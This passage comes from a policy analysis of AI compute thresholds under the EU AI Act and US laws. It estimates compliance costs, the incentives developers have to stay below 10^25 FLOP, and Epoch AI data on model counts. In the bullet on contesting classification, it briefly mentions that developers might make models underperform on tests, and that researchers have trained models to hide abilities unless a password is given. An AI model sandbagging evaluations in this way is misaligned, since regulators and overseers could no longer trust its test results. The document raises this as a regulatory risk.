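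In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, April 2024), AI policy writer Dean Ball compares compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks more strictly once they reach a certain size. Banks want to grow, so they have a reason to exceed that size anyway. But compute is a cost that companies already want to cut, so a threshold gives AI developers "yet another incentive" to use less of it.

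The contrast with banks is slightly overstated, because the largest AI developers want both more total compute and more capability from each unit of it. According to Nolan, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. But Ball is right that developers would look for efficient methods even without any law.

How much a threshold adds depends on how far above it the developer would otherwise be. Suppose the developer finds a method that gives the same capability with just enough less compute to reach 10^25 FLOP. At the lowest current price, $13 million per 10^25 FLOP, the savings are:

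| Planned run | Cut in compute needed | Compute bill saved | Extra reward from avoiding a $3.8 million burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 17% | $2.6 million | 146% |
| 2 × 10^25 | 50% | $13 million | 29% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 80% | $52 million | 7% |
| 10^26 | 90% | $117 million | 3% |
| 10^27 | 99% | $1.3 billion | 0.3% |

For a developer just above the threshold, the law more than doubles the reward for greater efficiency. For a developer at 10^26 FLOP, it adds almost nothing, and only if the method cuts compute by the full 90% needed to get below the threshold. A method that cut compute by 20% would save $26 million on such a run but leave the model subject to every duty.

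The final training run is also a small part of compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A method that made all of this work, including the final runs, 1% cheaper would have saved about $50 million a year. Running models for users costs much more. Anthropic would save about $100 million a quarter by cutting its total spending on compute and infrastructure by 1%. Competition adds to the pressure to cut costs. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to its filing.

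The burden also limits how much a developer should pay to avoid it. Spending $10 million on research to avoid a $3.8 million duty makes sense only if the new method keeps several models below the threshold. One year of the middle EU estimate equals less than 0.1% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, but 1.8% of Z.ai's $216 million and 2.7% of MiniMax's $141 million, over periods of about a year in 2024 and 2025. For a company the size of MiniMax, the high estimate would equal 16%, enough to affect which projects it funds. A change in research direction is therefore more plausible at small companies near the threshold than at the largest labs.

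If the duties changed research direction, the change would be easiest to recognise in methods that lower the official compute count without saving money. Developers already have good reasons to design more efficient models. They have less reason to publish synthetic data for free or to replace training with expensive computation when the model is used, although either can keep a model below the EU threshold. But these methods would be worthwhile only if they cost less than the developer saved on compliance.

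A cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP would not by itself show that the duties had changed research direction. Kleven and Waseem found that notches, where the tax bill jumps at a threshold, produce large responses even among people who otherwise adjust their income little when tax rates change. Similarly, many developers might trim their final runs by 10% without changing their research.

### What the model leaves out

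The formula treats each model separately, but a company shares many compliance costs across its models. A company that already has a model above the threshold would save only the recurring part of the middle EU estimate, €1.6 million, by keeping its next model below. At current prices, that saving would make staying below worthwhile for runs of up to about 1.5 to 1.7 times the threshold. The full burden matters most to a company deciding whether to cross the threshold for the first time.

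A growing company also does not stay near the threshold for long. If its preferred training run grows fivefold a year, like those of the leading developers, it goes from 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in about four months. Beyond that size, a $1 million burden no longer justifies a smaller run, even at 2024 prices. For such a company, staying below the threshold only postpones the duties by one model. A company that grows slowly, or serves a market that doesn't need larger models, could stay below for years.

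More companies will have to choose whether to stay below the threshold. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating past trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Some of their developers will be newcomers with no compliance staff and little revenue. If they also find it hard to borrow money for compliance, even a burden below the break-even point could deter them from crossing the threshold.

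Expected future duties add to the burden of crossing the threshold. If crossing brought a 10% chance of later duties costing $50 million, a developer should add $5 million to its estimate, which is more than the whole middle EU figure. It should do so only if staying below would spare it those duties, which is doubtful because a government can choose a different trigger for them.

The smooth curve for V(C) also leaves out competition. When customers can switch easily, a slightly weaker model may lose most of its sales, so a small cut in compute could cost the developer far more than the formula predicts. It could cost less in a market where customers mainly want a cheap model. Developers may also fail to respond to an incentive, just as many Pakistani taxpayers failed to respond even when earning less would have left them better off. But AI developers plan large runs carefully, so inattention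 is probably less common among them.

### Alternatives to staying below

Even when the burden exceeds the lost profit, training a smaller model may not be the cheapest response. A developer has several other options:

- It can choose a favourable estimate of its compute, within the Commission's 30% margin. This option covers a good part of the range that a $1 million burden affects, and it changes neither the run nor the research.
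- It can contest the classification, though the duties apply in the meantime, so this saves little unless the Commission decides quickly. Yew and colleagues warn that it also gives developers a reason to choose flattering tests or to make a model underperform on purpose. Researchers have already trained models to hide their ability on a chosen test unless the prompt includes a password.
- It can withhold the model from Europe. With γ = 0.3, this costs less than shrinking a run from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP if Europe provides less than about 15% of the model's value. A later European release costs less still. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a similar effect from privacy law. Separating users can be difficult, however. After the US export controls of June 2026, Anthropic shut off all access to Mythos and Fable because it could not reliably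 exclude foreign nationals, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, limited a new model's release to the United States. Neither company was avoiding a compute threshold, but the two cases show what restricting a release can involve.
- It can keep a connection to the European market while arguing that the AI itself is outside it. Yew and colleagues describe arrangements in which a model runs abroad and a person or ordinary software there passes on only a decision or a label. The Act's recitals try to prevent this by covering output intended for use in the EU.
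- It can keep the model in-house or present it as research. The Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. But the line between research and product is often unclear, the duties may cover in-house use anyway, and the developer gives up direct sales.
- It can comply more cheaply, by copying a published framework, reusing the evaluations it does for other reasons or limiting its work to what the AI Office will accept. This lets the developer keep both the larger model and the European market.

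## Does the argument that thresholds are only a first filter hold?

Many defenders of compute thresholds answer the worry that thresholds will change research direction without estimating any costs. They argue that a threshold only picks out models for a closer look, so a developer that stays below it avoids little more than that look. This describes the revoked American order well, but it fits the EU's AI Act less well because some of the Act's expensive duties come with the classification itself. Even a threshold that adds almost no burden may still pick out the wrong models.

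### The argument

Heim and Koessler note that compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. In a simple statistical model, if each of these three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3 ≈ 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

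They argue that such a crude measure should trigger only cheap duties, mainly notifying the regulator and testing the model. Expensive safeguards should depend on better evidence, above all the test results. They would allow some precautions, such as guarding the weights, before the results are in, as long as the developer can drop those precautions if the model turns out to be harmless. They also think stricter duties should have a higher threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, takes the same view and calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

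Under a law like this, staying below the threshold seems to save only the cost of the examination, E. But that is true only for a developer that expects to pass. If the examination has a probability q of leading to safeguards that cost M, the expected cost of crossing is

E + q × M

A developer that is confident its model is harmless saves roughly E by staying below the threshold, while one that expects bad results saves nearly E + M. So the developers with the most reason to avoid the filter are those whose models most need examining. This matters less if training with less compute also makes the model safe, or if the regulator can also examine models below the threshold.

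### Filters in other laws

Heim and Koessler point out that regulators in other fields already use easily measured thresholds as a first filter, as they recommend for AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. But concentration is much more closely related to harm than training compute is, so a polluter that lowers the concentration has usually reduced the danger. The contamination is also normally there before anyone tests for it, so the test has little chance to influence how a company designs its products.

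The EU's Digital Services Act applies extra duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users directly measures how many people a failure could reach, which is one part of the risk, and few platforms would turn users away to avoid a risk assessment. But the law is a poor precedent for a light filter, because a platform above the threshold must mitigate the risks it finds, as well as assess them, and pay for an independent audit every year. These duties are more like those in Article 55 of the AI Act than those in the American order.

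The closest match is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which requires an impact assessment for some kinds of data processing "on a large scale". Member states set their own thresholds, mostly based on the number of people whose data a company processes. The company's further duties depend largely on the assessment. For instance, it has to consult the regulator before processing the data only if the risk would remain high despite its safeguards. But the type of processing matters as well as the scale, because the large-scale test applies to sensitive data, such as health records, and to the monitoring of public places. A general compute threshold has no such second condition.

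### How well the AI laws fit

President Biden's order fits the argument well because it required companies to report on their security and red-teaming but did not require any particular amount of either. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that having to report would still have put strong pressure on companies, since a company would not want to tell a regulator that it had done no testing. They consider this pressure justified, but would let a company relax its security once it had shown that its model was safe enough.

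The California and New York laws also come fairly close. They mostly require disclosure, and a large developer's safeguards depend on the framework it has written for itself. If that framework requires stronger protection only for models that reach a certain level of ability, the expensive duties depend on evaluation results, as Heim and Koessler want.

The argument is harder to defend for the EU. In 2024, before the Code of Practice existed, Heim and Koessler admitted that the Act's mitigation and security duties might seem to go beyond what a compute threshold should trigger. They hoped the Code would tie these duties to test results. The final Code does so in part, through its risk tiers and its security exemption for less capable models. But many of the governance, monitoring and security requirements apply before any test has shown that a model is dangerous.

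Developers would have less incentive to stay below the threshold if the EU imposed some of the duties only after worrying test results. The middle estimate for the cost of the EU duties is €3.8 million. About €1.1 million of that is for evaluation, documents and helping the Commission examine the model, and the other €2.7 million is mostly for security, governance and delay. As a rough calculation, if the €2.7 million applied only after worrying results, and one model in five had such results, the expected cost would be 1.1 + 0.2 × 2.7 ≈ €1.6 million. At current compute prices, it would then be worthwhile to stay below the threshold for planned runs of up to about 1.5 to 1.7 times the threshold, instead of about twice.

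### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model is above the EU threshold can try to leave the systemic-risk category. Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of the model's "specific characteristics". *EU AI Act*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says the provider can show either that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities" or that it is safe despite having them. The Commission wants to see actual or forecast test results and strongly advises providers to include details of the model's design, data and training.

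The provider has the burden of proof. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model counts as having systemic risk from the moment it met the legal conditions, so a provider that stopped complying while waiting for the decision would take a considerable risk.

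The timing is also awkward, because under the Act a provider can submit these arguments with its notification, which for a large model is often due around the time training starts. Erben and colleagues note that it may be hard to show a model is safe before it exists, though the provider could compare its design with existing models. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer escapes further duties because of its evaluation results, whereas under the Act it may have to make its case before there is a model to evaluate.

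However, it should be getting easier to argue that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at any given time. In July 2024, they knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders estimated that a few others, such as GPT-4, had also exceeded that amount. By the end of 2026, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would probably be well behind the most advanced models, so its provider would seem to have a good case.

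Yet no provider is publicly known to have tried to get a model out of the systemic-risk category. An unannounced success might be hard to detect, because the Commission must publish a list of models that have systemic risk, and a model that left the category would not be on it. Providers may also see little point in trying. They would have to prove in some detail that their new model is not very capable. Quinn Emanuel also notes that the Commission has broad discretion and that the duties apply while it decides.

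### Does compute pick out the right models?

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere in 2024, doubts that compute is a good indicator of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on an essay by Hooker, describes small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, does better than the older Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

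The gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in parameters, because Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta's small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23, a factor of five. The example still supports Cohere's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

Even if compute predicted ability perfectly, it would miss other causes of harm. Cohere compares judging a model's risk by its compute to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, when a refrigerator and a dangling live wire may carry the same amount. A model that searches historical archives poses different risks from a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. Compute can also make a harmless model look dangerous, because a model that works in many languages needs extra compute for each and may cross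 a threshold without being unusually capable.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, citing Hooker. But they think thresholds should be used only for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and that bias and privacy should be dealt with through laws that apply regardless of a model's compute. Transformer's essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that such large-scale dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

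The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Compute is a poor guide to ability across several years because methods improve so quickly. It is a better guide among models released at about the same time, which is the comparison a filter for the newest models needs. Even then it can be misleading. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute.

Transformer also asks what would replace the filter. To judge every model by its abilities, somebody would have to test every model. At The Future Society's rates, evaluating a model trained with 10^24 FLOP costs about €460,000, so testing a thousand of them would cost about €460 million. Testing only 20 models trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost about €12 million. Small models could presumably have simpler tests, but testing all of them would still be a heavy burden for start-ups.

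### Cheap and accurate are different things

How much a filter costs developers and whether it catches the right models are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, 20 of them above the threshold. Ten of the 100 are dangerous, six above the threshold and four below. The filter then misses 40% of the dangerous models, and 14 of the 20 models it selects are harmless. If the duties cost each developer $50,000, the filter is cheap, but it would miss the same four models even if the cost fell to $500.

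Low cost does make it easier to correct such mistakes. Suppose that lowering the threshold would bring in 30 more models, including three of the four dangerous ones. At $50,000 each, the extra cost is $1.5 million, which most people would accept. At €3.8 million each, it is €114 million, nearly all of it spent on harmless models. A regulator that imposes light duties can set a low threshold and catch more dangerous models, while one that imposes heavy duties has to choose between missing dangerous models and burdening many harmless ones.

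Some critics argue that a filter will fail if developers can avoid it, however light its duties are. This argument is most convincing when avoiding the filter is easy. Biden's order had a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Cohere warned that a developer could escape it by keeping the share of such data low. If mixing in other data did not hurt the model, even a trivial duty might be worth avoiding. To stay under a general threshold, a developer usually has to accept a weaker model or find better methods, so light duties are much less likely to be worth avoiding.

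A threshold can also fail without anyone trying to avoid it. Erben and colleagues describe a future in which developers keep reusing the same base models and greatly improve them through post-training that takes little compute. Abilities would rise while compute barely changed, so thresholds would no longer give early warning. They saw no evidence of this in 2025. Lighter duties would not help if it happened.

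### Catching models below the threshold

One remedy is to combine compute with other measures, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommends for most purposes. California and New York add a revenue test, which spares smaller companies but can't catch a dangerous model that the compute test missed. To catch such a model, the law needs a second test that is enough by itself to trigger the duties.

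The EU has a second filter in the European Commission's power to designate models. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the number of users. The Commission says that autonomy or the ability to use tools can be decisive for models that power AI agents. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists.

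Designation weakens the incentive to stay below the threshold because it is most likely to affect the models that matter. A developer that matches the leading models with unusually little compute will attract attention, while one with an ordinary model probably won't. If the more efficient developer faces a 50% chance of designation, it can expect staying below the threshold to spare it at most about half as much in duties, plus whatever it gains from delay.

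That delay can be valuable. Quinn Emanuel explains that the duties for a model designated below the threshold begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, whereas a model above the threshold is subject to them as soon as it crosses it. A developer below the threshold may therefore sell its model for months before the duties apply. To have the designation reconsidered, it must wait six months and give new reasons.

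The Commission also has to find these models. Developers do not have to report a model just because it is unusually capable for its compute, and the Commission's evaluation unit is small. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. These are most likely to help once a model has users, which may be too late to prevent the first harm.

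### Raising the EU threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended a tenfold higher threshold mainly because the AI Office could not examine every model above 10^25 FLOP. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed that level by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. This roughly 80-fold range is a reason for caution, because a regulator can hardly plan for a workload that uncertain.

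France and Germany also pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. MLex reported in 2025 that experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way for companies to rebut the classification. Article 52(2) already provides one, so they presumably wanted something easier to use. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but National Law Review reports that the systemic-risk duties stayed on their original timetable.

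Raising the threshold would remove the incentive to stay below 10^25 FLOP. A company that wanted to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP could choose its methods without considering the systemic-risk duties, unless it expected the Commission to designate its model. This would help the smaller companies that would have to spend a large part of their budget on the duties and are therefore the most likely to change their research because of them.

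A threshold of 10^26 would create a new incentive to stay below it, but for a narrower range of planned runs. A run of that size costs ten times as much as one at the old threshold, so giving up the same fraction of it also costs ten times as much. At current prices, avoiding a burden of €3.8 million would justify staying below the new threshold for runs planned at up to about 1.2 or 1.3 times its size, compared with about twice the size of the old one. A developer whose runs grow fivefold a year would pass through that range in two months or less, instead of about five months.

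The EU threshold would then match California's and New York's, so a developer could avoid all three sets of duties by staying below it. This would strengthen the incentive to stay below the threshold, but only slightly. Adding $1.5 million a year for the staff who handle California's requirements would extend the affected range to about 1.3 or 1.4 times the threshold.

The filter would also miss more models. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 is about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, but only the older model would be above the threshold. The Commission would have to rely more on designation to catch models like the newer one.

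A single increase would not be enough for long either. Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 already exceeds the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted to cover. They therefore recommend reviews twice a year. Training compute roughly doubles every six months, so each review would have to allow for the next six months' growth when setting the threshold. Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of its compute, but Erben and colleagues warn that leading labs might then time their disclosures to influence the threshold.

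A rising threshold could also prolong the incentive to stay below it. With a fixed threshold, a growing company's training runs soon exceed the limit by so much that shrinking them to avoid the duties no longer makes sense. But if the threshold rises as fast as the company's runs grow, a company that starts just above it will stay there. It would then have to decide with every new model whether to do a smaller run, and would have more reason to invest in methods that keep its runs below the threshold.

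## Have AI developers stayed below the thresholds?

No developer seems to have said publicly that it made a model smaller to avoid a compute threshold, and many companies, including Mistral in France, have trained models above 10^25 FLOP. Public data can't rule out that others limited their training compute to stay below a threshold. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are rough, and so few models fall close to a threshold that a missing one would be hard to notice.

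### What avoidance would look like

If the duties made developers shrink their training runs, models would bunch just below a threshold and leave a gap just above it. At the middle cost estimate for the EU duties, €3.8 million, the gap would run from 10^25 to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The lighter American duties would leave a proportionally much narrower gap, from 10^26 to less than 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

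To be a response to the AI Act, a cluster of models just below the threshold would also have to start after December 2023, when EU negotiators settled the law. Developers could have responded at any point after that, even before the systemic-risk duties began to apply in August 2025. The cluster should then stay just below the threshold. If tight budgets were the cause, it would move upward as chips improved and the same money bought more compute.

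xAI must have begun training Grok-3, the first model above the American order's 10^26 threshold, while the order still applied. A run of that size takes months, and Grok-3 came out the month after President Trump revoked the order. The release date alone could wrongly suggest that xAI had waited for the revocation. Other developers' earlier models were not close to the threshold. The largest estimate for any of them is 5 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

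### The models above 10^25 FLOP

Nobody appears to have published a bunching test for AI models. The most useful public data are in a list by Epoch AI of 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP. The list stops in mid-2025, and no later count of the same kind seems to be available. It gives a compute estimate for 25 of the models:

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models | Examples |
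|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 | Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Huawei's Pangu Ultra |
| 1.2 to 2 × 10^25 | 3 | Claude 3 Opus, Nemotron-4 340B |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 |
| 4 to 10 × 10^25 | 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4.5 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 |
| Above 10^25, but no figure | 8 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora |

There is no gap above the EU threshold. Nine models used between one and two times the threshold amount of compute, and ten used between two and four times. Six of the nine exceeded the threshold by about 20% or less. An even spread on a logarithmic scale would put two or three in that range, and avoidance would put even fewer there.

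The excess may not mean anything, though. Inflection announced a round figure of 10^25 FLOP for training Inflection-2. It said its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead recorded 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, reasoning that the better model had probably used at least as much compute as its predecessor. So one of the six models may belong below the threshold.

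Models just below 10^25 FLOP are harder to count, because Epoch AI was searching for models above that threshold. It names a few that came close, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 7.9 × 10^24 and Meta's video model Movie Gen at slightly under 10^25. It also found 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't confidently place there. If many of those were at 9 × 10^24, that would look like developers bunching below the threshold, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they were.

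There is a gap around 10^26, between GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. But models do not cluster just below the threshold, and a gap is unsurprising with so few models of that size.

All these models predate the EU duties, so the list mainly shows the distribution before the duties existed. The largest developers have kept increasing their training compute since then. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest estimated run over time and finds exponential growth continuing up to August 2026. The chart can't show what happened to developers with smaller runs, who have more reason to avoid the threshold.

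### How many models should there be?

A proper test requires an estimate of what developers would have trained without the law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) comes closest to providing one, although its purpose was to tell regulators how many models to expect.

They start with all the compute used for AI worldwide and assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in data from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90% of the compute, those in the next factor of ten get about 9%, and so on. They draw models at random from each size range until its share of the compute runs out, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

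| Models released by the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP (90% range) | Above 10^26 FLOP (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, every observed count fell inside its 90% range. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this result supports it less than it seems to. The method also gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, compared with the 24 Epoch AI had found, but for that year they had set the largest training run to its actual size.

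Other forecasts are similarly uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80 depending on whether investment stalls or booms.

Epoch AI's count of 33 models by mid-2025 fits the forecast for the end of that year. A count well below the forecast of 51 at the end of 2026 could be a sign that developers are avoiding the threshold. Kumar and Manning warn that regulation might make companies less willing to release models above a threshold. But a low count could also have other causes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for instance, finds that developers released fewer notable models overall in 2025 than in 2024.

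The distribution of models by training compute would be better evidence than the total number. Kumar and Manning's method assigns each size range about ten times as much compute as the range below it, but each model in the range also uses ten times as much, so every range has about the same number of models. The median forecasts imply about 15 new models in 2026 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and about 15 more between 10^26 and 10^27. If developers did not respond to the law, there should be roughly as many models between half the EU threshold and the threshold as between the threshold and twice that amount.

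So few models are trained just above the threshold that avoidance would be hard to detect from one year's count. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 covers 30% of the distance to 10^26, so it should contain about 4.5 new models a year. If the duties pushed half of them below the threshold, about two would remain. But if the yearly number varies randomly around 4.5, there would be two or fewer in about one year out of six even without avoidance.

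Three years of data would allow a much better test. The forecasts imply about 14 models in this range from 2026 to 2028, and the probability of seven or fewer by chance would be only about 3%. At the American threshold, the gap would be so narrow that the same method predicts barely one model a year in it, so a test would take far longer.

Even the three-year test requires knowing how much compute each model used. When a developer doesn't publish enough detail, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores, and it found that these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily appear anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Models clustered tightly below the threshold would then appear spread across the gap, hiding it. Estimates based on better information also have wide margins, and Epoch AI labels a figure in its main database "Confident"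 if it is accurate to within a factor of three.

### European developers

Mistral apparently doubled its compute and moved further past the EU threshold between two models it released after negotiators had agreed on the Act. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that Mistral Large 2, released that July, used 2.1 × 10^25. If the EU duties were deterring anyone, they would likely deter European companies like Mistral, which can't easily give up their home market. Both estimates are imprecise, especially the first, which Epoch AI worked out from the cost of the run and the price of renting chips. The error could be large enough that Mistral Large was below the threshold.

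Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), is a better candidate for a model kept below a threshold on purpose. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, estimate that training the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the EU threshold. They designed the model with the AI Act in mind.

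However, the compliance they describe concerns data. They removed text from websites that had opted out of AI training, which cut their main English dataset from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and they trained the model in a way that stops it from reciting long passages. Their other main aim was to cover more than 1,800 languages. Neither aim requires a small model, and they list training larger ones among their next steps.

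The size also has practical explanations. The run took about 6 million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer. The team estimates that a smooth run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, so reaching 10^25 FLOP at the same speed would have taken about 134 days. Apertus also resembles Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has the same number of parameters and used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and copying a proven size is a common way to reduce the risk of an expensive failure.

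The next version, Apertus 1.5, stayed at 70 billion parameters. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), it came out in July 2026 and was trained on 17 trillion tokens of text, plus images and audio. One pass through the text would take about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the images and audio would add to that. The project has moved a little closer to the threshold without clearly crossing it. This would be consistent with avoiding the threshold, but also with reusing the same supercomputer and a similar recipe.

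The project does advertise its compliance. Slides from CSCS (2026) compare Apertus with Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama and OpenAI's models, and mark only Apertus as meeting Article 53 of the Act. That article applies to general-purpose models of any size.

No developer has admitted to avoiding the threshold, but that is weak evidence that none has done so. A company gains little by announcing that it made a model smaller to escape safety duties, and the announcement might prompt the Commission to look at the model more closely. Developers that dislike the threshold can also lobby for a higher one, which is more respectable than avoiding it.

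### Signatures, notifications and withheld releases

Most leading Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, responded to the EU duties by signing the Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. A developer planning to stay below the threshold would have had little reason to care about the Code's safety chapter.

xAI signed the safety chapter alone. It supported that part but called the copyright provisions an overreach, which means that it accepted the chapter for the largest models and rejected the ones for models of every size. Meta refused to sign at all, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Refusing doesn't exempt Meta from the duties. The Swiss National AI Institute also states that it is not a signatory, though it publishes a code of practice of its own for Apertus.

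It is unclear which companies have notified the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it does not seem to have done so as of December 2026. The list would show which companies accept that they are above the threshold, including some whose compute outsiders can only guess.

Some companies have kept AI products out of Europe, but none appears to have given the systemic-risk duties as its reason. In June 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its dispute with regulators at the time was about using people's posts as training data. That same month Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although the model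 had been trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute.

### Other explanations for a small model

Even if better data revealed a cluster of training runs just below 10^25 FLOP, cost and the scarcity of chips could explain it. At current prices, a run at the EU threshold costs about $13 million to $23 million, which may be what a mid-sized company can afford. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the leading training runs have grown about fivefold. If the largest developers keep taking more of the supply, others may have to settle for smaller runs. Stanford HAI notes that almost all of these chips come from a single manufacturer in Taiwan, and US export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy.

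One way to separate these causes would be to compare developers that sell in Europe with similar ones that don't. Both groups face high chip prices, but only the first has to comply with the Act. However, the two groups together would have only 4.5 models a year, which is very little data for a comparison.

Public data are also getting worse where avoidance is most likely. Stanford HAI finds that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. Erben and colleagues report that among the makers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute, so they had to base much of their advice to the Commission on limited data and informal conversations with employees.

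The dataset behind Epoch AI's forecast includes a smaller share of models further from the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 156 were notable enough to be included. As the largest runs grow, models near 10^25 FLOP will become less notable and more of them will be missing. Epoch AI also doesn't count a model separately if it is only a further-trained version of an earlier one, so it would miss a developer that kept its main training run small and relied on heavy post-training.

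The Commission could run a much better test than outsiders can, because it receives estimates in providers' notifications and can also ask for figures on smaller general-purpose models. It would still need to know that providers had reported those figures honestly and completely. For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

Even complete records would cover only the models that developers trained. They would not show that a start-up had decided against attempting a large model because of the duties. They might also not show that a laboratory had moved ten researchers from scaling to distillation, since its next model could be the same size as before. Evidence of such decisions would have to come from budgets, hiring plans and internal documents, which AI companies rarely publish.

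## What have firms done at regulatory thresholds in other industries?

Economists have much better data on thresholds in other industries than anyone has on AI. French firms cluster just below 50 employees, where some labour rules begin, and those closest to the threshold also file fewer patents. In the United States, listed companies have stayed below disclosure thresholds mainly by borrowing more, with no clear change in their research. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit under US export limits, but it would otherwise have lost sales in China altogether.

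### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It must also start a profit-sharing plan and report its employment contracts to the government every month, and it faces higher costs if it dismisses ten or more people at once. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records to estimate the total cost of these rules.

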